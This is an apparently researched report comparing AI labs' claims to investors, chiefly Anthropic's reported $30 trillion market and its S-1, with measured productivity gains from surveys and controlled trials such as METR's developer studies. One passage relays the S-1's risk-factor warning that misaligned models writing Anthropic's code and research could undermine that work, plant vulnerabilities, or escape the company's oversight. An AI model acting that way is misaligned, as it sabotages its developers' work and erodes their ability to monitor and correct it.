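# Are AI labs' productivity claims to investors consistent with the measured gains on individual tasks?

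## What is being compared when AI productivity claims are tested?

Productivity is the output that a worker, company or country gets from its inputs, such as hours of work and machinery. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, raise money from investors partly on the expectation that their products will increase productivity. Economists check that expectation by timing workers on single tasks, asking them about their jobs, and looking for effects in company and national statistics.

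AI labs' claims to investors seem to conflict with economists' measurements. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of world output. Measured gains on single tasks are usually 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in real workplaces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve Board staff, judged that AI's effects on productivity growth across the US economy had been small so far.

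These numbers differ in size and in what they measure. The $30 trillion is an amount of spending, a trial result is a change in how fast someone completes one task, and the Federal Reserve paper concerns a country's growth rate. They could all be right at once, but checking this requires converting them into common terms.

### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by labor, capital and other countable inputs combined, so it captures the part of output that the quantities of those inputs do not explain.

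The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, illustrates this with imaginary companies that dig trenches. Alice's ten employees dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's company digs a mile a day with two people and an excavator, so its labor productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two companies' inputs cost the same in total and their TFP is equal. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but his company digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules the work better or trains his people more.

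Suppose AI saves a company an hour of work that costs $50. If the company pays $10 for the AI, its labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) both rise. If it pays $50, labor productivity rises just as much, but TFP doesn't change because the company has only replaced $50 of labor with $50 of AI. The lab's revenue is what its customers pay, so we can't infer from high revenue alone how much TFP has risen.

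The choice of measure currently affects whether US productivity appears to be growing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that labor productivity had grown solidly in recent years, while total factor productivity (TFP) had grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Federal Reserve researchers took this to mean that individual employees were working faster but the workforce as a whole was not becoming more efficient.

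Government statisticians do not measure AI's contribution directly. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in the second quarter of 2026, at annual rates, output in US business outside farming grew 1.7% and hours worked grew 0.3%, so labor productivity grew 1.4%. AI affects this figure only if it changes output or hours, and the figure does not separate its effect from those of other causes.

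### Time saving and speedup

Trials and surveys often measure something narrower, the time that a task takes. The time saving is the percentage by which AI shortens the task. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time. One follows from the other:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − time saving)

| Time saving | What remains of a 60-minute task | Speedup | Rise in output per hour on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
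| 10% | 54 minutes | 1.11 | 11% |
| 20% | 48 minutes | 1.25 | 25% |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 5 | 400% |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 10 | 900% |

The larger the time saving, the more each additional minute saved increases the speedup. On a task that originally took an hour, going from an 80% to a 90% saving frees only six more minutes but doubles the speedup from fivefold to tenfold. A lab that advertises a tenfold speedup and a researcher who reports a 90% time saving are describing the same gain.

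"A productivity gain of 60%" can mean 60% more output per hour, which cuts the time a task takes by 37.5%, or 60% less time per task, which raises output per hour by 150%. Comparing a trial with a lab's estimate requires knowing which measure each one uses.

Time savings over several years compound, so the yearly percentages can't simply be added. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, found that each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8% cut in the time a task took. At that rate, a task would take 0.92⁵, or about 66%, of its original time after five years. That is a saving of 34%, compared with the 40% given by adding the yearly cuts, and a speedup of about 1.5 times.

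### One saved hour at four levels

Researchers can look for productivity gains in a task, a job, a firm or the economy. If an office worker spends five hours of a 40-hour week on a report and AI cuts that to four, the time saving on the task is 20%, a speedup of 1.25 times. The saving across the whole job is 2.5%, because the other 35 hours of work take as long as before.

Saving an hour a week is realistic, at least with the AI tools of a year or two ago. Users in research on the Danish labor market reported saving that much on average, according to Tech.co's *Study: AI is Creating More Tasks for Workers*. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) is based on a survey of 5,512 workers in Korea in May and June 2025, which asked about their tasks one by one. Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, working time fell by 3.8% on average, or about an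 hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of those users reported little or no change. Across all workers, including those who had not used AI that week, the average saving was 1.4%.

The worker may use the saved hour to take things easier, in which case the employer gets no extra output from it. Suh and Oh also asked their respondents how much they now produced, if their output before AI was 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gain mainly as leisure on the job. The correlation does not quite establish that, because it shows that people who saved more time did not report more additional output but leaves open how much output changed on average. If Suh and Oh are right, workers benefit from an easier day, but the benefit does not appear in productivity statistics because paid hours and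 output stay the same.

By contrast, more than 80% of Danish workers said they put the saved time into more work, and fewer than 10% said they took it off, according to Futurism. Anders Humlum, a University of Chicago economist and coauthor of the study, pointed out that even then, the gain depends on whether the next task is productive.

Some of the hour may not be saved at all, because someone has to check what the AI wrote, and Tech.co notes that in many cases AI created new tasks that offset the time saved. The extra work can also fall to other people. Xinqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a technology company where product managers with AI tools began writing code and engineers spent additional time helping colleagues learn to do it, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Their evidence comes from eight months of observation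 and more than 40 interviews, according to a Berkeley interview by Laura Counts. It is good evidence that this happens, but we can't tell from one company how often.

A firm gains only if it sells more, sells something better or pays for fewer hours. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* argues that scattered minutes rarely add up to any of these unless managers decide how to use the time. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies had given workers AI tools without yet working out what to do next. Managers may also misjudge the gain. Fortune reported that about 750 executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta perceived larger improvements than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The bank attributed the gap to output that had yet to arrive, but overoptimism among the executives could also explain it.

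A firm's gain can also differ from the economy's, so company accounts can overstate or understate what the country gains. If the office worker's firm uses the hour to win a client from a competitor, its sales rise, the competitor's fall and national output barely changes. If the firm cuts its prices instead, its revenue may stay flat while its customers get more for their money.

A firm's eventual gain can also be larger than the time saved on individual tasks suggests. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) gave the example of electric power. Manufacturers had laid out their factories around a large central engine, with belts that drove the machines. Electricity made a different layout possible, but the largest gains came only after firms learned to reorganize production around it. Timing tasks in an old factory with a new electric motor would have missed most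 of the eventual benefit.

AI can also produce economic gains through new products. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites work by Babina and colleagues, who measured firms' AI investment by their employees' AI skills and found that this investment raised growth mainly through product innovation, especially at larger firms. Trials that time existing tasks don't measure gains from new products. The economy could therefore gain more or less than the savings on individual tasks.

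### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose AI eventually makes an economy 10% more productive. This is a one-time rise in the level of output. If it takes ten years, it adds about one percentage point to annual productivity growth over that decade (1.10 to the power of one tenth is 1.0096). US labor productivity has grown just over 2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so growth would run at about 3% for a decade and then return to about 2%. Output per hour would remain 10% higher than it would otherwise have been.

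A permanent increase in the growth rate has a much larger effect. If the extra percentage point continued indefinitely, the gap would be about 10% after ten years, as before, but 34% after thirty.

The same 10% gain adds 1.9 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over five years, and half a point a year if it is spread over twenty. So a small effect on this year's growth does not rule out a large effect on the eventual level. A series of one-time gains, say from a better model every year, looks the same as a higher growth rate for as long as it continues.

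Forecasts can make it easy to confuse total growth with annual growth. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* estimates that language models will raise productivity by 20% over the next decade, or 1.8% a year if spread evenly. That would nearly double the long-run American growth rate, but mistaking the 20% for a yearly rate would overstate the estimate by a factor of eleven.

### Four kinds of claim

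Labs and their backers make claims of four kinds, and each needs a different test.

Time-saving claims are about how much faster people finish tasks with AI, so they are directly comparable to trial results once both are in the same units.

Market-size claims give a total addressable market, the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured the whole market it describes. Anthropic's reported figure starts from all the work AI models could do, according to Nolan. This makes it close to a sum of wages. It doesn't include an estimate of time saved or a date by which customers would buy.

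Revenue claims concern what customers will pay a lab, and valuation claims concern what investors think its future profits are worth. Nolan mentions Anthropic's reported aim of nearly $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade. He puts present world output at $120 trillion, so the sales target is less than 0.2% of world output, while the $30 trillion market is 25%. A lab could exceed its sales target many times over and still fall far short of the market it describes.

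Claims about economy-wide growth are the most demanding, because the gain has to survive the whole way from the task to the national accounts.

A claim is consistent with the measurements if it could be true given what researchers have measured. The measurements support the claim only if they are more likely when it is true than when it is false. Recent American productivity growth illustrates the difference. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that labor productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. The latest yearly figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Faster growth is consistent with a boost from AI, but also with other causes, and Carollo and colleagues think the pickup probably reflects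 factors older than generative AI.

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) proposes a sharper test that compares industries. If AI is behind the pickup, productivity growth should have risen more in the sectors that use AI most. The information sector is among the heaviest users, and FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows its productivity growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. This is some support for an AI effect, but the sector could have sped up for other reasons.

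A market-size claim is hard to test in this way because it describes work that AI could do, at no particular date. A disappointing trial or a flat year in the national statistics does not contradict it. The claim is consistent with almost anything researchers have measured so far, so investors can learn little from that consistency.

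## What have AI labs told investors and customers about productivity?

### Market size

In August 2026, Corrie Driebusch reported in The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's market was $30 trillion, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's market would be more than twelve times that.

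Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26. Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and describes its opportunity as expanding that amount, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh's paraphrase of the first pages (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). An amended S-1 soon added third-quarter results (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Parekh does not mention the $30 trillion figure, and it remains unclear whether either version gives it as a total addressable market.

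SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI lab xAI, had claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in its own S-1 in June. Such claims have grown quickly since 2019:

| Company | Date | Figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeWork | 2019 | $3 trillion | An offering that the company later abandoned |
| Uber | 2019 | $6 trillion | Its initial public offering |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $28.5 trillion | Its S-1 |
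| Anthropic | August 2026 | More than $30 trillion | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | More than $40 trillion, as the value of knowledge work | Its S-1, in Parekh's paraphrase |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has no public prospectus to compare with these, though Parekh expects it to file next year. But its 2018 charter defines the company's goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which describes much the same market without estimating its value.

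Anthropic's figure is so large because it counts spending on labor, whereas a software company would usually count spending on software. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that if Claude does a job from end to end, its market is essentially the labor market for that work. Anthropic had not explained its calculation as of mid-September, according to *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). The general method is to add up the pay for work that AI could do, across every occupation and country. For example, if a country has a million accountants who each earn $80,000 a year, their combined pay is $80 billion. If AI could do 60% of their work, accounting would add $48 billion to the market.

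The International Labour Organization estimates that workers worldwide earn a little over half of world output, or about $60 trillion. So $30 trillion is roughly half of their earnings, and the $40 trillion in the S-1, if it also refers to pay, is about two thirds.

The method's main weakness is that it prices AI at the wage of the person it replaces. A company that pays $100 for an hour of legal work has little reason to switch to an AI that also costs $100. If the AI costs $20, the market for that hour shrinks to $20. A lab therefore can't capture the whole $30 trillion and also save its customers money on the same work.

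Other companies would also take a share of the saving. In the Yicai article's hypothetical example, the customer keeps $20 of the saving as profit, $5 goes to a cloud provider and $5 goes to a company that builds specialized AI agents. Competition returns some more to customers, and the model maker gets only part of the total. Brunicki similarly told Nolan that cheaper models built on open-source systems could limit how much of the market Anthropic captures.

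Current AI prices are far below wages. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of Claude's enterprise version who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At $900 a year per user, Anthropic would need about 33 billion such users, four times the world's population, to collect $30 trillion. Programmers use Claude much more, and an AI that did whole jobs could cost much more per user.

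The method could also understate the market. If legal advice became five times cheaper, people might buy much more than five times as much of it. They might also buy services that nobody can afford today, which have no wage bill to count. Anthropic's talk of expanding the value of knowledge work, as Parekh relays it, fits this possibility better than it fits simple replacement. But the size of the market would then depend on how much new demand appears, which we can't work out from present wages.

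Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion claim "nonsense" and pointed out that the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. His comparison does not disprove the claim, because Anthropic can sell worldwide and the world's workers earn more than $30 trillion. The objection about prices is stronger, since it applies even if AI becomes able to do all of that work.

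Brunicki defends such a figure by saying that professional investors treat it as a kind of mission statement and forecast revenue over about five years from the company's contracts, products and current markets. The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings read the S-1 in roughly this way in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). They weighed Anthropic's revenue growth against its spending commitments and concluded that the valuation still looked like a bubble. Dina notes that SpaceX's record market estimate did not hold up its share price, which also suggests that large market figures have limited influence on investors.

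But this defense doesn't cover everyone who buys the shares. Brunicki himself said small investors are more likely to take the number at face value.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its risk factors

The S-1 also contains claims that are easier to check. According to Rijo, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Because this compares two Claude models, it measures a fall in the cost of using AI, not how much time or money AI saves compared with a person working alone.

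A 40% cut in the cost of AI can raise a company's net gain by much less than 40%. Suppose a company spends $10 on AI to save $50 of labor, a net gain of $40. If the AI becomes 40% cheaper, the company spends $6 and its net gain rises to $44, an increase of 10%. Cheaper AI could have a larger effect by making it worthwhile to use on more tasks, but the 40% figure doesn't measure this either.

Anthropic's plans for future models depend on a much bolder productivity claim, about its own researchers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. This means using AI to develop better AI, which then speeds up the next round of development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

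Anthropic describes the same plan as a danger in its risk factors, the section of a filing that lists what could harm the business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Anthropic warns that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems and future models. It also warns that it could lose track of what is happening in its own operations as it relies more on Claude. Preventing these problems takes careful checking, which offsets some of the time saved.

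The share of code that AI writes is also a weak measure of productivity, because programmers do more than type code and AI may write the parts that took them least time. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By spring 2025 the share was above 30%. That June he estimated on a podcast that AI had increased the speed of Google's engineering by about 10%. The gain is probably larger now, since coding models have improved a lot, but these figures show that the share of code AI writes can be much larger than the increase in engineering speed.

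Investors may also read revenue per employee as a measure of productivity. Parekh puts Anthropic's at more than $6.6 million and connects it to the company's use of its own models. Anthropic's employees may well produce an unusual amount, but the company gets its high output per worker partly by using a lot of expensive equipment. It spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per employee also depends on prices and on how many people want the product.

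Customers' gains also have hidden drawbacks, which Anthropic's prospectus barely covers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they let a machine exercise it for them. Chakravorti's example is a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying too much on an algorithm. Anthropic does acknowledge that human oversight can fail when companies are under pressure to raise productivity. Chakravorti, a business school dean who maintains a register of harms from AI, argues that sellers can exaggerate AI's benefits by ignoring the cost of checking its work.

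The cost of checking AI output affects the labs' revenue as well as their customers' productivity, because a customer that finds checking too expensive will use AI for less of its work. Small or uncertain gains for ordinary users are therefore a danger to Anthropic's shareholders too, besides the many dangers that the risk factors cover.

### What customers gained

The labs and their customers also publish results from particular workplaces. The numbers are often large, and what they mean depends on who measured them and what the comparison was.

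One of the most dramatic claims is in Anthropic's customer story about Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company that used Claude to draft clinical study reports, the long documents that describe a drug trial to regulators. According to the story, a draft that had taken more than ten weeks took ten minutes. If one person worked full-time for those ten weeks, that is 400 hours of work and a 2,400-fold speedup.

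But the ten minutes covers only the time software took to generate a draft, which people then had to check. The ten weeks is how long people took to produce a document, probably including time when they were waiting or working on something else. The companies reported the figure themselves, without a comparison group. Even if drafting became instant, the drug trial would take as long as before. So the result is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up one task, but we can't use it to estimate the gain to the drug company.

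OpenAI published broader figures in a December 2025 report on enterprise AI, based on a survey of about 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Users of ChatGPT's business version said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8–12% of an eight-hour day. These savings are relative to each worker's own estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The companies surveyed had also already chosen to buy the product, so their workers are probably keener on it than average. The labs have other ways to estimate time savings, including from records of conversations with their models, but these also rely on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

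Microsoft's figures have come from both experiments and surveys. In its 2023 letter to shareholders, Microsoft said GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, raised developers' productivity by up to 55%. This figure seems to come from an experiment in which programmers with Copilot finished a task in about 56% less time. If so, Microsoft understated the result, because taking 56% less time means producing 127% more per hour on that task. But the experiment tested only one short programming task, and few developers spend their whole day on work like that.

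In late 2024 the UK government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Excel, by giving it to 20,000 civil servants for three months. The civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. As a customer, the government had less reason than Microsoft to exaggerate the savings, but the estimates were self-reported and the trial had no control group.

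The UK Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot users in the same period and found no evidence that the time they saved had made the department more productive. The gain may have been too small or too recent to detect, or staff may not have used the saved time to produce more. Either way, the finding doesn't contradict Microsoft's claim that Copilot saves people time.

These results also date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. A test of an assistant that drafts emails is weak evidence of the gain from an agent that can finish a day's programming by itself. Newer products could save much more, but a company that cites customers' results to sell them should say which product the customers used.

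### What executives told the Federal Reserve

*How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives described more recent gains to Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, at a conference in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The executives spoke mainly as users of AI, so they had less to gain than the labs do from overstating its benefits, though a chief executive still has reasons to make the company look efficient.

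Max Levchin, who heads the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. The two figures are equivalent if engineers' time is the only cost, because the engineers would need one fifth of the time to do the same work. But a new feature also requires product managers, legal review and the AI itself. Cutting the total cost by 80% would require other people to work faster too, or the engineers to become more than five times as productive. Levchin may have meant only the engineering cost. Brown does not describe how Affirm measured either figure.

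Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, said the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year, an increase unprecedented in its 15-year history. The count comes from Stripe's own records, so it's less likely to be biased by wishful thinking than a guess about time saved. We'd expect such an increase if AI makes starting a business much easier. But Stripe may also have won customers from competitors, and the number of new businesses doesn't show how many survive or what they produce.

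Erik Wexler, who runs the nonprofit health system Providence, said AI tools that transcribe appointments were saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day, which is 20–40% of a ten-hour day. His figure applies only to some doctors, presumably those with the most paperwork, so it is compatible with the much smaller average saving in Suh and Oh's Korean survey. An average across all of Providence's physicians would be more useful to an economist or an investor.

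The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, was more cautious at the same conference. He predicted that AI's economic impact would disappoint both utopians and doomers, because regulation and limited competition slow change in sectors such as health care, education and housing. His caution is notable because his firm invests heavily in AI, though he has also long opposed the kinds of regulation he blames. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a February 2025 interview that the real benchmark for AI would be a world economy growing at 10% a year, but he did not promise that AI would meet it.

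No one spoke for Anthropic at the conference, although the company has published its own growth scenarios. Chad Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work at Anthropic, was in the audience, but Andreessen said Jones could not speak because the company was preparing to go public.

### What securities law requires

US law restricts what a company may say publicly about its shares before it first sells them to the public, so that buyers rely on the prospectus. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, it cited a rule that allows only a few basic facts and said the notice was not an offer to sell securities. Other rules let a company sound out large institutions privately, so a market-size figure can reach professional investors before it appears in a public document.

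A company is strictly liable for its prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought the registered shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The company can't use that defense, but it can reduce the damages by showing that something else made the shares fall.

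Government review does not guarantee that the claims are true. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks whether a company has disclosed what the law requires, but it doesn't decide whether the market is worth $40 trillion.

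Forecasts usually get more legal protection than statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as revenue targets and plans for future products. A company is protected from private lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the forecast as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even if the warnings are inadequate, investors who sue have to show that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

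Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. The usual reason given is that a company selling shares for the first time has no record of public reports and forecasts for investors to check. Its owners also have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because they benefit immediately from a high price. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, can therefore use the safe harbor for forecasts on earnings calls, while Anthropic could not use it for forecasts in its S-1.

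Anthropic still has other defenses. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts often dismiss claims over a forecast if specific warnings came with it. They also tend to treat vague optimism as something no reasonable investor would rely on. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if leaving out facts about the basis for an opinion makes the opinion misleading.

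This partly explains why a prospectus can contain both enormous ambitions and a long list of dangers. Anthropic's risk factors take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan. Lawyers have good reason to include every plausible risk, so we can't infer from a warning in the S-1 how likely Anthropic thinks that risk is. But candor can also hurt a company. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

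The law most constrains the claims that are easiest to test. If Anthropic had no basis for stating that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40%, investors could point to a false statement about the present. An estimate of the value of all knowledge work is much harder to challenge, as long as Anthropic describes what it counts, because the estimate can be accurate no matter how much of that value the company collects.

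The SEC has acted against exaggerated claims about AI, often called AI washing, but its best-known cases concern claims about what a product already did. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they made false statements about their use of AI.

Two later cases involved claims closer to productivity. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million on the claim that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, contract workers made the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was essentially zero.

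## How much time does AI save in controlled trials?

Most of the customer results that labs cite have no proper comparison group. A randomized controlled trial creates one by randomly choosing which people get AI or which tasks they may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be alike in most other ways, so a large difference in speed between them probably comes from the AI.

People who choose to adopt AI early may be more productive anyway. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) helps show how much this matters, because it covers both people who chose to use AI and people randomly given access to it. Starting in March 2026, Anthropic recruited 1,208 social scientists who work with data, 248 of whom already used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. These early adopters started 24% more research projects than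 nonadopters and posted 27% more papers, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*. Anthropic randomly picked 400 of the other 960 and gave them two months of free access to its coding agent, Claude Code. After six months, the 400 had started 14% more projects than the remaining 560, but had submitted or posted only 3.5% more papers.

The 95% confidence interval for the 3.5% increase is −6.4% to +14.5%, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. It includes zero, so the extra papers could be due to chance. Even the top of the range is only about half of the early adopters' lead. Longer practice with agents may explain some of that lead, but much of it probably reflects how early adopters already differed from others.

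The choice of tasks can mislead in a similar way. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, points out that developers may save their strongest model for their hardest work, which takes longer and fails more often. The best model could then look the least productive. Some trials therefore randomize by task instead of by person.

### The early positive results

In early 2023, MIT economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and brief reports, and let about half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. The less skilled writers saved the most time, according to the summary of early research in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

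Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a similar pattern in customer support. The company they studied gave workers an AI assistant at different times, which let them compare workers who had it with those still waiting. This isn't a randomized trial, but it's more reliable than comparing volunteers with everyone else. The current version of the paper covers 5,172 workers and reports an average gain of 15% in issues resolved per hour. An earlier version reported a 34% gain for novices. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

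*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) provides the largest early evidence on programmers. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggests completions for lines or blocks of code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Developers newer to their company gained more.

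If the developers worked the same hours, completing 26% more tasks means they spent 21% less time on each. That is well below the 56% saving in the short programming exercise that Microsoft used in advertising Copilot. Developers in that exercise wrote a basic web server from scratch, a job that resembles many examples in a model's training data. A separate trial at Google, which used a more realistic task, also found a saving of 21%.

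These studies mostly tested people on tasks where they could learn from the AI or needed little background knowledge. Experts who know a project thoroughly benefit less from general advice, and wrong suggestions set them back more.

### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 expert developers for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had contributed to them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting new work.

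Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

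The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into three. Most earlier field studies counted completed tasks or lines of code, so they could have this problem.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate accounts for this.

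Nearly everyone had expected the opposite. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time | Time with AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
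| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers' estimate after the trial is the most surprising of these, because they had already done the work. They misjudged AI's effect on how long tasks took, even though they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, both with and without AI.

The screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. Developers also reported the time for each task themselves, but it's much easier to report how long a task took than to guess how long it would have taken without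 AI.

This gap is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. But we can't correct those surveys by subtracting 39 percentage points, because the gap may be smaller for people whom AI does speed up.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much from AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of what it generated. It also lacked unwritten knowledge of how each project worked. The trial was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

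Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but that group slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The sample is a more serious limitation. A study of sixteen people working on mature projects is weak evidence about beginners or new projects, where Becker and colleagues say AI may substantially speed up work. Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to take part.

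### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

With AI, tasks took returning developers an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", which would literally be a slowdown, but the minus sign refers to the change in time. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.22 times as fast. Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

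METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because a coin flip might force them to do the work without AI. Those tasks were probably the ones where AI saves the most time.

For example, a developer might have one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, and another that takes two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 22 hours to four, a saving of 82%. If the developer submits only the second task, the trial measures no saving. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI would cut from 20 hours to two.

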